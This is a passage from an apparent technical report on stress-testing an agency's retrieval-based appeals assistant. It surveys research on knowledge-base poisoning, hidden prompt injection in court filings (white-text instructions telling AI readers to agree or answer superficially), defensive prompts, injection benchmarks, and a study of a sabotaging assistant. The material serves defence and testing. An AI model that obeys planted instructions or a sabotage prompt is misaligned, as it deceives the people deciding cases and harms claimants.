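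Song and colleagues also tried the PoisonedRAG approach with a single document on two smaller models. The retriever returned the document 99% of the time, but the document misled the models in only 51% to 59% of those cases. Their own method misled the models in 79% to 81% of the cases where its document was retrieved, but the comparison favours it because only their method used feedback from failed attempts. Before any revision, its overall success rate was 53% and 56% on the two models, against 58% and 51% for PoisonedRAG. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) also restricts the attacker to one text per query and reports better results than existing attacks, so Song and colleagues' method is not the only way to attack with a single document.

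### Shifting a judgement with genuine arguments

Many decisions have no single factual answer, and an attacker can influence them without inventing facts. *FlippedRAG* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 30 controversial public topics, using a knowledge base of about 500,000 documents with arguments for and against each position. The attacker added short pieces of text to between three and ten documents on the favoured side to make them rank higher. Because the system retrieved three documents, a successful attack could leave the model with arguments from only one side.

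The attacker could query the system without limit and used its answers to train a copy of the retriever. Across three open models, about 40% to 50% of answers flipped to the attacker's side. The average answer moved by about 0.46 on an opinion scale from 0 to 2. With Qwen3-Embedding-4B, one of the strongest retrievers available, the success rate on Llama 3 was 30% (9 topics) or 40% (12 topics), depending on which side the attacker favoured. With only 30 topics, small differences between retrievers mean little. In some cases the answer moved away from the attacker's side.

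Chen and colleagues also report a 20% shift in the views of people who used the system. For the appeals assistant, the comparable risk is a set of real past appeals that all support the same outcome, so testers should check whether the retrieved items are balanced as well as whether each one is true.

### False evidence beside good evidence

Health questions are closer to consequential decisions than trivia questions are, and they often have an answer that medical evidence supports. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli et al., 2025) used 22 questions about COVID-19 treatments and 27 about other treatments. Human assessors had already judged web pages on each question as helpful or harmful, and two of the researchers had helped to generate deliberately misleading documents for an earlier study. The researchers put these documents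 directly into the context, so the results measure only whether a model believes them, not whether a retriever would find them.

In the first test, each of six models received one document at a time. On the 27 general health questions, in neutral wording, GPT-5 was right 81.6% of the time with no document and 98.7% with a helpful one. Its accuracy fell to 43.4% with a harmful web page and to 2.6% with the most damaging kind of generated document. The people who wrote the harmful web pages were probably not trying to deceive a retrieval system, so false evidence can occur without an attacker.

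GPT-5 did better on COVID-19, where it was right 31.1% of the time when given the most damaging documents. Amirshahi and colleagues suspect that developers trained models more heavily to resist misinformation about the pandemic. If so, an agency that decides obscure benefit claims should expect results closer to the lower figure.

Amirshahi and colleagues found that helpful documents reduced the damage to GPT-4.1's accuracy, by an amount that depended on the mix of documents. On general health questions whose wording leaned towards the right answer, accuracy was 92.5% with no documents and 1.7% with the most damaging document alone. Adding one helpful document raised it from 1.7% to 39.1% or 45.0%, depending on the order of the two documents. With ten passages, accuracy was close to 100% when eight were helpful and about 4% when eight were of the most damaging kind.

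In a further test, a ranking model chose the ten passages from a mixed collection, and about 94% of its choices for the general health questions were adversarial. GPT-4.1 then answered 13% of neutral questions correctly. But the collection held six adversarial documents for every helpful one, and adversarial documents made up 77% of it before ranking. Few attackers could achieve that share in a government knowledge base. The test therefore shows what happens after the retriever has failed, but doesn't measure how often the retriever would fail.

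The wording of the question also affected accuracy. Given harmful web pages, GPT-4.1 was right 50.9% of the time when the question leaned towards the right answer and 32.6% when it leaned towards the wrong one. An officer who asks "Why does this claimant not qualify?" may therefore get a worse draft from the same documents than one who asks whether the claimant qualifies.

### From wrong answers to wrong decisions

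*The Illusion of Choice* (Choi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, measured decisions, which none of these experiments did. The study used artificial decision tasks with known right choices to compare people who used a retrieval system for advice with AI agents that made the decision themselves. Some used a neutral system and others a manipulated one.

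According to *The Illusion of Choice*, manipulation reduced decision accuracy by up to 50 percentage points for people and up to 28 for agents. Even after disclosure, only 60% of the people in the manipulated condition recognised the manipulation. Agents corrected their first decision after new evidence in 93% of cases, compared with 40% for people. But agents also reported manipulation in 48% of cases where there was none, compared with 30% for people.

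The 40% figure is a concern for any system that relies on human review. An appeals officer who reads a misleading draft before the evidence may stick with the first impression. The false-positive rates also matter, because officers would soon ignore alarms if half of all clean drafts triggered one.

The experiment does not show how much of this harm came from retrieval, because the manipulated system combined poisoned sources with instructions to reframe the retrieved evidence strategically. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to test the system with neither manipulation, with each one alone, and with both. Altered instructions alone can do great damage. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) describes an experiment by Benton and colleagues in which people had 30 minutes to make a simulated business decision from 40,000 words of material. Of those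 with a helpful assistant, 19% decided wrongly, compared with 56% of those whose assistant was instructed to sabotage them aggressively.

The combined attack also requires an attacker who can rewrite the instructions. A claimant or an outside author can supply a false document, but only the operator, the supplier or someone who has broken into their systems can change the instructions. The drops of 50 and 28 points therefore apply to a threat model with a dishonest or compromised supplier, and are not an estimate of the effect of a planted guidance note.

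The smaller drop for agents also does not show that an agency would be safer without human decision-makers. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* reports that agents respond far more strongly than people to weak cues in how someone presents the options. Whether people or agents are easier to mislead seems to depend on the task and the kind of manipulation.

### How realistic the tests are

A sceptic could object that these attackers know the questions in advance, compete for very few places in the context, and target old models. The table shows how far each objection applies.

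| Study | What the attacker knows | Planted or altered texts, and places in the context | Models that answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | Exact question | Five texts for five places | PaLM 2, GPT-4 and six others |
| Song and colleagues | Exact question, plus feedback from the system | One text for five places | DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3, GLM4.5 and two smaller models |
| Chen and colleagues | Topic, plus feedback from the system | Three to ten texts for three places | Llama 3, Mixtral, Vicuna |
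| Amirshahi and colleagues | Exact question, for the most damaging documents | One text alone, one of two, or a share of ten | GPT-5 for single documents; GPT-4.1 throughout |

The objection about known questions is the strongest. Recent work still assumes that the attacker knows the questions; in *InceptionRAG* (2026), the attacker selects the target queries beforehand. When the attacker doesn't know the queries, there is better evidence that planted passages will be retrieved than that they will change the model's answer. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) notes that attackers can write passages that rank highly for queries they have never seen, even in other subject areas. But when Zou and colleagues tested an earlier attack of this type on Natural Questions, its texts made up 99% of those retrieved and produced the attacker's answer 1% of the time. Those texts were strings of random characters, so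 they contained no false evidence to support the attacker's answer.

A decision system may be easier to attack this way than a general search tool, because its cases resemble one another. A false note about care needs only has to look relevant and authoritative in appeals about care needs, which all apply the same rule. This is an inference from how such systems work. The experiments above do not test it, so an agency would need to run its own open-target test.

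PoisonedRAG succeeded less often when the retriever returned more texts than the attacker had planted. But retrieving more texts helps only if the extra ones are legitimate, and in the health study GPT-4.1 did badly when most of its ten passages were adversarial. Song and colleagues' single planted document often succeeded even when legitimate texts could fill the other four retrieval slots.

Most retrieval systems split long documents into pieces before indexing them, which can cut a planted passage in half. *Confundo* (2026) argues that existing attacks work only when documents are short enough to escape splitting, and presents an attack designed to survive it. The success rates reported for older attacks may therefore overstate how often those attacks would succeed in a working system, but this doesn't show that splitting is a dependable defence.

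Newer models are not necessarily more resistant to false evidence. Against the most damaging documents on general health, GPT-5 scored 2.6%, no better than GPT-4.1 at 4.4%, although it did better on COVID-19. GPT-5 dates from August 2025 and newer models have replaced it, so its figures cannot establish how a current system would behave. Models from the same period also differ. *Architecture Matters* (2026) cites a benchmark of 13 attacks and seven defences in which systems based on Anthropic's Claude resisted markedly better than others. A buyer should test the model that the supplier will use, and repeat the test when the supplier replaces it.

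The subject matter of the tests deserves the same care, because a good result on encyclopedia questions is weak evidence of how well a system will handle questions about benefit rules. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) treats the domain of the stored documents as a main factor in security, and the gap between COVID-19 and other health questions supports that view.

### Limiting the influence of any one passage

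Some defences are designed to keep planted text from determining the answer even when some of it reaches the model. The best-known example is RobustRAG, described by Chen and colleagues. The model first responds to each retrieved passage separately, and the system then combines the responses securely. A false passage therefore cannot affect how the model interprets the others.

A majority vote is the simplest way to see what such a defence can guarantee. Suppose that, before the attack, c of the retrieved passages lead to the right answer and w lead to the attacker's answer. The attacker replaces m passages. In the worst case, every replaced passage was a good one, so the right answer keeps c − m votes and the attacker's answer has w + m. The right answer is certain to win only if

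c − m > w + m, or m < (c − w)/2

If all five retrieved passages support the right answer, the vote still returns that answer when planted passages replace two of them. If only three support it and one already supports the attacker's answer, a single planted passage can force a tie by replacing one of the three. PoisonedRAG uses five planted texts, enough to fill all five places, so the vote offers no guarantee against it.

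Any guarantee of this kind therefore assumes a limit on how many retrieved passages the attacker controls. The limit applies to the passages in the context, not the whole knowledge base, so "only 0.1% of our documents could be false" does not satisfy it. The guarantee also requires enough genuine passages that lead to the right answer. Where the agency has published only one guidance note on a rare condition, there are few genuine passages to outvote a forgery. If one person can submit several documents under different names, each document counts as a separate vote.

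The method also assumes that a single passage can support an answer, but legal and administrative decisions often require several. One passage may give the rule, another an exception and a third the claimant's diagnosis. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) includes a test for attacks in which a planted passage is harmless alone but misleads the model when combined with genuine evidence. Answering from each passage separately might block that attack, but it could also stop the model from reaching a correct decision that depends on several sources.

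Other defences, such as TrustRAG, look for agreement among the retrieved documents. An attacker can respond by planting documents that support one another, and *Cordon-MAS* (2026) tests defences against this attack, among others. According to *Semantic Chameleon*, which cites the same benchmark of 13 attacks, combinations of defences worked better than single ones but still left some risk.

Testers also have to measure how much a defence harms results on legitimate cases. *GuardRAG* (2026) reports the share of good documents that each filter wrongly removes. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework* notes that the usual definition counts a refusal as a failed attack, so a defence can score almost perfectly by refusing most questions. For example, an appeals assistant that refused to draft anything would score well on that measure, even though it would be useless to the officers.

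### Building a test for the appeals assistant

The test needs a clean baseline. Testers can take 200 closed or invented appeals with agreed outcomes and run each one with and without the false evidence. Suppose 20 drafts are wrong on the clean run and 50 on the poisoned run. The net increase is 30, but a case-by-case comparison might show that 35 drafts went from right to wrong and five from wrong to right. To test a defence, testers should run both versions again with it switched on. *Prevented is Not Protected* keeps all four answers for each query, which shows whether a defence has prevented errors or introduced new ones.

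The test copy of the knowledge base should hold the agency's actual guidance and a full range of past appeals, with personal details removed where necessary, so that the planted text competes with realistic documents. The planted text should go through the same splitting, indexing and ranking steps as any other document. Testers should vary the number of planted texts and record how many of the retrieved passages are planted, because a test with one false passage among five is very different from a test in which all five are false.

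Testers should use the queries that the system normally produces. If the assistant builds its search from the case file, testers should let it do so rather than type a question that happens to match the planted note. If officers type the questions themselves, a sample of their real wording will include the leading questions that made GPT-4.1 less accurate. For an open-target test, someone other than the author of the false note should choose the appeals.

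For each run, testers should record the rank of the planted text, whether the assistant refused to draft, whether the recommendation was right, and whether it was the one the attacker wanted. *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (2026) uses similar measures. Someone also has to read the drafts, because a program that searches for "six months" would count "The guidance note says six months, but the regulation says three" as a success for the attacker, even though that sentence repeats the false claim without accepting it.

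Finally, appeals officers should decide a sample of cases using the drafts, without knowing which ones the false evidence has affected. Some drafts should be clean, so that testers can count false alarms as well as missed attacks. Officers should have the same files and time per case as in their normal work. If they usually have ten minutes for an appeal, a test that allows them an hour will overestimate how often they catch a false note.

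## Testing for hidden instructions in submitted documents

A language model may follow an instruction it finds in a document, even though the document's author has no authority over the system. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the instruction comes from material the model reads rather than from the user. Unlike false evidence, an instruction doesn't have to mention the facts of the case, so fact-checking will not expose it.

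### Why a model may obey a document

When someone uploads a PDF to the appeals assistant, software has to convert it to text before the model can read it. Sagin explains in *Quando a petição vira armadilha* that most systems extract the characters stored in the file, without looking at the page as a person would. White letters on a white background come out as ordinary text. Copying the whole page into a plain text editor shows roughly what the model will receive.

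The model receives this text and the operator's instructions as one sequence. *Prompt injection em petições e o paradoxo da integridade processual* (Ramos Neto, Pessoa and Albino, 2026) states that nothing in a model's structure strictly separates a developer's instructions from the material it processes. Operators can mark where a document begins and ends, but the markers are also text, so someone who knows the system can forge them. Developers train models to give priority to the operator, so a model is less likely to obey instructions in a document, but it still can.

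The attacker is often a party entitled to submit the document, who does not need to plant anything in the knowledge base. Unlike false evidence, a hidden instruction is not visible to the opposing party, so they cannot answer it. For this reason, the judge in the Connecticut case described below compared hidden instructions to a private communication with the court. Concealment also makes it easier to tell manipulation from advocacy. A one-sided medical letter may be legitimate evidence, but a claimant has no obvious legitimate reason to hide instructions to an AI system in it.

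### The Parauapebas ruling

On 12 May 2026, a labour court in Parauapebas, in the Brazilian state of Pará, ruled on a worker's claim against an employer. In the initial petition, the worker's lawyers had used white text on a white background to instruct any AI reading the document to answer the claim only superficially and leave the supporting documents unchallenged, whatever other instructions it received.

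Accounts differ on whose AI this was meant for. *The Court Prompt Injection Was the Harmless One* (Lee and Wood, 2026) describes it as an instruction to the court's system. But the defendant is the one who answers a claim and challenges its documents, so the wording better fits a tool used by opposing counsel. Ramos Neto and colleagues, citing the third page of the ruling, report that the judge found the text was meant to manipulate any AI the other side might use and, in theory, the court's own. The other side's AI could then have produced a weak defence, and the court's could have produced a compromised draft judgment.

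Sources also differ on how the text was discovered. According to a news item from TRT-4, the court that built Galileu, the program detected the text, alerted the user and kept the text from being processed, and the judge examined it before taking any action (English copy in AI Incident Database, *Report 7314*, 2026). Sagin says that the court noticed irregularities in the document and revealed the text by changing its colour. Both could be true if the judge changed the colour after the alert. Ramos Neto and colleagues report that, according to the ruling, the text was discovered while Galileu was processing the petition, which supports TRT-4's version.

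The court fined the two lawyers 10% of the value of the claim, or about R$84,250, and reported them to the bar. The defendant had never filed a defence for the text to weaken, but the judge held that the attempt was complete once the lawyers filed the document, whether or not it worked.

### The Connecticut ruling

In July 2026, Matthew Elliott, the plaintiff in *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*, who had no lawyer, filed a motion containing an instruction in tiny white text for any AI reviewing the document to agree with it. According to Berman's *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection*, the court found that the text also included an instruction to treat a clerk's earlier decision as an error to correct in his favour.

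A person found this text without detection software. 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* reports that someone working for the court noticed unusual white space, while Lee and Wood say the judge, Walter Spader Jr., caught it on a printout. Elliott hid more messages in later filings, even after the court warned against it. On 6 August, Spader withdrew Elliott's permission to file electronically but let the case continue on paper. According to SC Media's *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection* (2026), the prompt injection is believed to be the first documented attempt of its kind on a US court.

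The court does not use AI to review filings, so the text had no effect on any ruling. But Berman quotes the judge as saying that the court used Google's Gemini to translate a foreign decision and AI features in Westlaw, a legal research service, to check authorities. If an agency says it "doesn't use AI on submissions", a planner should therefore ask whether individual staff ever paste a submission into a general-purpose AI tool.

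Elliott told 404 Media that the text was an audit, which would either go undiscovered because no AI read the motion or confirm that an AI had read it. Instead, a person found the text. The design would also have failed as a test, because if the court had granted the motion, Elliott could not have known whether an AI had followed the instruction or the judge had agreed with the argument. To find out, Elliott would have needed the same motion without the hidden text for comparison, and a legitimate test would have required the court's permission.

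### What the known cases can establish

These cases show that people attempt the attack in real proceedings and that courts catch some attempts. Other reports suggest that Parauapebas was not an isolated case. Brazil's National Council of Justice (Conselho Nacional de Justiça) records in a plenary decision, published as *Nota Técnica* (2026), that the Superior Court of Justice has found such petitions in its own files and is mapping them. The Rondônia state bar suspended a lawyer under investigation for allegedly hiding commands in a petition, according to Rondônia Dinâmica's *OAB RO afasta cautelamente advogado investigado por uso de prompt injection* (2026).

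This evidence doesn't give a success rate, because nobody knows how many filings contained hidden instructions, how many of those reached a model, or how many changed its output. In the two rulings, the instructions could not have affected a decision because one court blocked the text and the other had no AI reading it. Both filings used white text, one of the simplest forms of concealment. This may mean that most people who hide instructions use simple methods, or that courts mostly catch the simple ones.

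A search of old filings could improve the count. The national repository, Codex, stores court documents as plain text and held about 3.6 billion of them by 2023. Sagin expects this format to make hidden text easy to find in any future audit, but plain text does not record which words were white. Searchers could look for sentences addressed to an AI, then check the original files to see whether those sentences were hidden. Even a complete count would not show which instructions had worked.

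Ramos Neto and colleagues argue that if a hidden instruction succeeds undetected, this proves that the court accepted the AI's output uncritically and so broke its duty of human supervision. That will often be right, but it assumes that a careful reader would notice the problem. A summary that omits one argument can read perfectly well, and a judge would discover the omission only by reading the original filing, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary.

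### The Brazilian courts' technical notes

A week before the Parauapebas ruling, the intelligence centre of the courts in Minas Gerais, Brazil (CIJMG) published unusually detailed advice on this attack in *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026). The paper advises judges to use AI only for narrow tasks, such as summarising or extracting information, and never to let it weigh evidence or settle the merits. It also suggests automatically removing hidden text from files and using a second model to check the first one's output for signs of manipulation.

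The note includes a defensive prompt for judges to paste in before asking for a draft. The prompt instructs the model to ignore instructions from the parties, report any it finds, and write a separate chapter that condemns the party responsible, sets the maximum fine, and refers the matter to the bar and to prosecutors. Asking for this chapter conflicts with the note's own advice against delegating decisions. It is also risky, because a false alarm would come with a penalty already drafted. In Parauapebas, Galileu reportedly gave the technical facts and proposed no action, which is a better pattern to copy.

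In July, Acre's courts endorsed the Minas Gerais note in CIJAC's *Adesão à Nota Técnica CIJMG nº 19/2026* (2026) and adopted an eleven-point protective prompt from TRF5, a federal regional court. The prompt, which the user has to insert at the start of every session, tells the model to treat everything in the case file as inert data. If the model finds serious signs of an attack, it must withhold the draft until the user confirms. Defensive prompts are easy to add and work with any tool, but they enter the same stream of text as the attack and depend on the model to follow them. A buyer should ask for test results with and without the prompt before counting it as a protection.

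The national note, Conselho Nacional de Justiça's *Nota Técnica n. 2635739 de 09 de junho de 2026* (2026), relies more on the software around the model. It recommends a separate system that prepares documents before the model reads them. This system would record each passage's font size, colour, contrast and position, and separate what a reader would normally see from anything suspicious. The model would work mainly from the visible text. The system would keep the suspicious text out of the model's context but store it, with the reason for its removal, for a person to examine. The council also suggests that courts certify each detection in the case record, which would let the parties respond.

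The Conselho Nacional de Justiça is more cautious than Minas Gerais about the last two lines of defence, output filters and human review. Output filters work well against content that can be defined in advance, such as passwords or confidential identifiers, but less well against a slanted summary, which may contain nothing forbidden. The Minas Gerais note says that a full critical reading by the judge's staff neutralises any instruction that gets past the filters. The council warns that human review can become a formality in busy courts unless reviewers can see the sources behind each statement and the passages that the system found suspicious. The council's view is better supported, since people in *The Illusion of Choice* seldom corrected a first decision after seeing new evidence.

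### What the benchmarks measure

Benchmarks can measure how often hidden instructions succeed, which court cases cannot. *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (Yi, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduced BIPIA, the first benchmark for this attack. The researchers planted instructions in emails, web pages, tables, news articles and programming questions, then checked whether a model carried them out while doing an ordinary task with the material. All 25 models they tested were vulnerable to some degree. On text tasks, more capable models tended to be more vulnerable, perhaps because they are better at following instructions, including planted ones.

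Later benchmarks tested systems' actions rather than their answers. *InjecAgent* (2024), by Zhan, Liang and colleagues, tested 30 AI agents on 1,054 cases in which a tool returned text containing a planted instruction. An agent based on GPT-4 followed the planted instruction in 24% of cases, and more insistent wording nearly doubled that rate. *AgentDojo* (2024), by Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, added realistic office, banking and travel tasks, so testers could measure both how many attacks a defence stopped and how much it interfered with legitimate work.

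Developers have since replaced the models tested, so these results are useful as history and as test designs, but not as estimates for a system bought today. Sagin writes that newer models increasingly resist simple injections, though none is immune. In one informal trial, 404 Media gave Elliott's motion to ChatGPT and asked for a decision. ChatGPT ruled against the motion and, when asked, replied that it had noticed the hidden text and ignored it. A single trial can't establish a rate, and the reporters did not run the motion without the hidden text for comparison.

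ChatGPT also flagged the text as a credibility concern. That might be reasonable when the filer wrote the text, but claimants often upload letters written by others. If an employer's letter contained a hidden instruction and the model rated the claimant as less credible because of it, the instruction would still have affected the case. Testers should therefore count changes that hurt the claimant as well as changes that help.

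The benchmarks also give the model plain text, so they do not test whether a file parser picks up white text from a PDF submitted to a court or benefits office. They mostly check whether the model performs a conspicuous action, such as an unrelated task or a payment, but in the appeals assistant the more likely harm is a draft that looks normal and recommends the wrong outcome.

### Testing pairs of files

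A paired test covers both stages. Testers copy a file and add only a short marked text to the copy. They run both versions through the same system and compare the results. The marked text contains a unique reference for tracing and a harmless instruction, such as to add a particular nonsense word to the summary. The tests use invented appeals on a separate copy of the system, so they can't affect anyone's case.

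Testers then check whether the marked text appears in the parser's output and in the exact material that the system sends to the model after any screening. They also check whether the model followed the instruction and whether the recommendation changed. A model may follow an instruction to add a nonsense word but refuse to change a recommendation, so testers also need a version in which the marked text instructs the model to recommend a particular outcome.

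Suppose testers run 100 pairs with that second version. The parser extracts the marked text in 80 of them, and screening removes it from 20 of those, so it reaches the context in 60. The recommendation changes as requested in six. The overall attack success rate is

80/100 × 60/80 × 6/60 = 6/100

The rate among files whose marked text reached the model is 6/60, or 10%. If the supplier installed a parser that extracted all text and the screening stopped working, the overall rate could rise from 6% to about 10% with no change to the model.

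Models can also give different answers to the same input. If two runs of the clean files disagree on four of 100 appeals, several of the six changes may be due to chance. Testers should run the clean files more than once to measure this variation. They should also make a third copy of each file, with a neutral sentence in place of the instruction, to see whether merely adding text has the same effect.

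The Conselho Nacional de Justiça recommends testing both the model and the document pipeline, using petitions, PDFs, images and retrieval databases. Its test list includes tiny type, low contrast, hidden layers, comments, file metadata, and images that mislead optical character recognition (OCR), the software that reads text from pictures. It warns that very short tests can create a false sense of security, and asks for varied scenarios and attacks that adapt to the defences.

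Some of the marked text should be visible. The Connecticut judge said Elliott was free to address the court's possible use of AI in plain words that everyone could see. Such a sentence would pass a check for hidden formatting, but a model might still follow it. The agency should know how its assistant responds to such sentences before a claimant's representative includes one in good faith.

### Detection at intake and limits on the model

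Lee and Wood argue that the harm a hidden instruction can do depends on whether anything screens the document before the model reads it and on what the model's output can do. One of their examples is Vincent, an AI assistant from the legal research company vLex. In December 2025, researchers at the security company PromptArmor showed that hidden text in a document could make Vincent display a false login page over the chat window. Anything the user typed there would have gone to the attacker. vLex fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it.

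Screening at intake can stop a hidden instruction before the model reads it, and it leaves evidence for a person to examine. A check for white or tiny text would probably have caught both court filings. Such checks can also produce false alarms, because scanning software often puts an invisible layer of recognised text behind the image of a page to make it searchable. A filter that flagged every invisible layer would flag many ordinary medical letters. Testers should include such scans among the clean files and report how many the filter flags.

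A system can also turn each page into an image and use OCR to read only the visible text. Sagin says that OCR does not pick up invisible text, but that few systems rely on it alone when a file already contains text. However, Elliott pointed out to 404 Media that pale grey text could survive printing and scanning, so the order to file on paper would not necessarily stop the practice. OCR also makes mistakes on poor scans, which could harm claimants whose evidence is handwritten or badly copied.

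Limiting what the model can do helps when screening fails. The appeals assistant has no need to open web links, send messages or edit the agency's records, so the supplier can remove those abilities. *AgentDojo* offers some evidence for this approach. A filter that gave the agent only the tools it needed for its task cut the attack success rate to below 10%. A detector that screened incoming text achieved a similar rate but interfered with many more legitimate tasks. The tool filter could not help when the attacker's goal required only the tools that the task needed.

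That exception describes the main risk in a decision system. An attacker who wants an appeal allowed only needs the assistant to recommend allowing it, and writing recommendations is the assistant's job. The agency can narrow that job instead. The Conselho Nacional de Justiça recommends fixed output formats, such as a summary limited to facts, requests and disputed points, with the supporting page cited for each. It also suggests that if a tool is built only to summarise, the system should block phrases that sound like a ruling or send them for review. A hidden instruction could still make the model omit a fact or misstate one, but an officer could check each entry against its page.

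For the appeals assistant, screening and removing unnecessary abilities are the easier changes to justify, because neither should alter drafts on most honest files. Replacing the recommendation with a fixed summary would remove the output an attacker most wants to control, but also much of what the agency bought the assistant to do. Before deciding, the agency could run the paired files through both versions and compare the reduction in altered outcomes with the extra time officers need for each appeal.

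## Testing whether ordinary submissions can bend the body of past cases

Someone can influence a system that decides by precedent without submitting anything false or hidden. They bring real cases they are entitled to bring, choosing those whose outcomes will help them later, and the system stores the results. For example, a representative who handles hundreds of disability appeals could take some to a decision and advise other claimants to withdraw, and the stored appeals would reflect those choices.

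Lawyers call this strategic litigation, and it is a normal part of legal practice. The best-known example is *Brown v. Board of Education*, a US case in which lawyers challenged school segregation to undermine the "separate but equal" doctrine much more widely. An agency cannot treat such filings as misconduct, but it can find out how much the choice of cases changes later decisions and decide whether that influence is acceptable.

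Filters for malicious text would find nothing here, because the documents are genuine and each stored outcome is the one an officer reached. A check of sampled labels, like Xiaohongshu's, would also pass these cases. Only the mix of cases is unusual, and that can't be seen in any single document. A forged past record, by contrast, contains a false entry that a check could in principle catch.

### A model of strategic litigation

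*A Machine Learning Theory Perspective on Strategic Litigation* (Dutz, Shao and colleagues, 2025) models strategic litigation as a problem of choosing training data. The model has a high court, a lower court and a litigator. The high court decides every case x by a fixed rule f*, which returns a ruling for or against the plaintiff. The lower court uses a fixed learning method A to learn its own rule f from the high court's past rulings, S_h, and f has to agree with all of those rulings. The litigator knows both f* and A, and wants the lower court to follow a different rule, g.

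The litigator picks a set of new cases to bring. The high court rules on them, which gives a set of labelled cases S_l, and the lower court learns again from everything decided so far. The litigator's aim is to minimise

Pr_{x∼D}[ f(x) ≠ g(x) ], where f = A(S_h ∪ S_l)

and D is the distribution of future cases that the litigator cares about. The litigator controls which cases enter the record but not how the high court decides them. In most of the analysis they choose from a finite pool, because nobody can litigate a hypothetical case.

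One version of the model places cases along a line from 0 to 1, and the lower court copies the ruling in the nearest past case. Dutz and colleagues use it to show that a litigator can gain by losing a case. In their example there are no past rulings, and the lower court decides every case for the plaintiff by default. The litigator wants plaintiffs to lose everywhere except in one short stretch of the line, which holds a share s of future cases. The high court disagrees with the litigator about every case, so the litigator will lose any case they bring. They bring one from the short stretch, and the high court rules against the plaintiff. That ruling is now the only precedent, so the lower court decides every later case against the plaintiff. The share of cases it decides against the litigator's wishes falls from 1 − s to s.

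Other examples show why the effect of a single case can mislead. A litigator who always brings the most helpful next case can cause an error that no later case will repair. In another, any one new case moves the lower court further from the litigator's goal, but several together reach it exactly. For cases on a line, Dutz and colleagues' algorithm finds the best set from the pool in a number of main steps that grows with the square of the pool's size.

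In a second version, each case has d measured features, and the lower court uses a support vector machine. This method separates won cases from lost ones with a flat boundary and makes the gap on either side as wide as possible. Only the cases closest to the boundary determine where it lies. A litigator who can bring any conceivable case can produce any achievable rule with two cases, while one who must choose from a finite pool never needs more than d + 1.

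The high court's honest rulings still limit what the litigator can achieve. No selection of cases will produce the litigator's preferred rule, g, if it points 90 degrees or more away from the court's own rule, f*, or if an earlier ruling under f* already contradicts it. Each past ruling against g therefore narrows what the litigator can obtain.

### What carries over to a retriever

The nearest-case version resembles a retriever, since both treat similar cases as guides to one another. The division of powers also matches, since claimants choose which appeals to bring and officers decide them. In a system as simple as this version, a new precedent has the most influence where few others exist. For example, an early decision on a newly recognised illness could guide every later appeal about it, while another decision on back pain would probably change little.

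The result that two cases suffice does not carry over to retrieval-augmented systems. A support vector machine draws one boundary for all cases, so a ruling at one point can affect decisions far away, whereas a stored case in a retrieval system can affect a new decision only if it is among the few the retriever returns. A system that consults five or 16 past cases is also harder to sway with one filing than a court that copies the nearest ruling.

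The litigator in the model can predict every ruling and is the only person bringing new cases. Dutz and colleagues acknowledge both simplifications and suggest studying noisy courts and rival litigators. In practice, even an appeals representative who can compare hundreds of decisions can only estimate how an officer will decide the next case, and other people's appeals keep entering the store.

The model may understate the risk in one respect, because its high court never changes its rule in response to the litigator's cases. In the appeals assistant, the officer reads a draft based on earlier cases before deciding a new one, so a skewed set of precedents could affect the decision, which the system then stores. None of the studies covered here measured this loop.

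Finally, the lower court in the model must follow precedent, whereas a language model may ignore a past case's outcome or respond to its facts instead. How much a filer can influence later decisions depends heavily on which of these a particular language model does.

### How much existing systems rely on precedents

Four studies of content moderation show how much accuracy a system can gain from past decisions. The oldest, *Case Law Grounding* (2023), retrieved up to 15 past cases, had a person or a language model mark which ones applied, and based the decision on those. *Customize Multi-modal RAI Guardrails with Precedent-based predictions* (Yang, Tran and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to unsafe images. Each stored precedent includes a label and a reason that the model itself wrote.

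In Lu and colleagues' voting system, each stored case has one vote and its own similarity threshold for casting it. The threshold is higher where the signs of a violation are subtle. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (October 2026) tested Jev and Laya, two models that read text but return a choice or a probability instead of prose. This study is the most useful of the four for isolating the effect of precedents, because it only added five past cases and kept the written rules and the list of possible answers fixed.

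| Study and task | Without precedents | With precedents |
|---|---|---|
| *Case Law Grounding*: forum moderation and toxicity ratings by language models | Accuracy with written guidelines | 20.8 to 32.9 percentage points higher in four of five groups |
| Yang and colleagues: unsafe images, GPT-4o | F1 score of 0.584 with all policies in the prompt | F1 score of 0.726 |
| Lu and colleagues: four risk levels, original policy | 49.8% average precision for a model given the policy | 64.9% for the same model with retrieved examples; 84.6% for the voting system |
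| *Benchmarking System One Models*: picking the exact rule broken, Jev | 52.7%, 48.4% and 29.4% on three test sets | 65.1%, 53.6% and 51.6% |

Precision is the share of labeled posts that deserve the label. The F1 score combines precision with the share of violations found, and a perfect score is 1.

The gains are large but not universal. *Case Law Grounding* found no significant improvement on the forum r/AmItheAsshole. Precedents lowered Laya's accuracy at picking the exact rule by 1.4 points on one set, and made it markedly worse at telling offensive posts from harmless ones on a set of offensive tweets.

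*Case Law Grounding* also compared binding precedents, which determine the decision, with precedents that people read before deciding freely. In the four groups where binding precedents beat written rules, non-binding precedents did not significantly outperform the rules. If that holds elsewhere, an agency faces a trade-off, because binding precedents improve decisions the most when the precedents are good but also give a filer the most influence.

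Lu and colleagues changed the moderation policy so that 20% of the posts in their benchmark received a new label. After staff relabelled the affected cases in the library, the voting system's average precision fell only slightly, from 84.6% to 82.9%. A language model that kept using the old library fell from 64.9% to 54.1%. The two systems differ in other ways too, but the result shows that stored outcomes can encode a policy and continue to influence decisions after that policy has changed.

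None of these experiments included an adversary who chose what to submit. Lu and colleagues come closest when they warn that a label can win votes because it is common in the library, and that near-duplicate cases can overwhelm a vote. They present both as faults of library design. A law firm or campaign group that files many similar cases could produce the same pattern without meaning to.

### Outcomes and facts can pull in opposite directions

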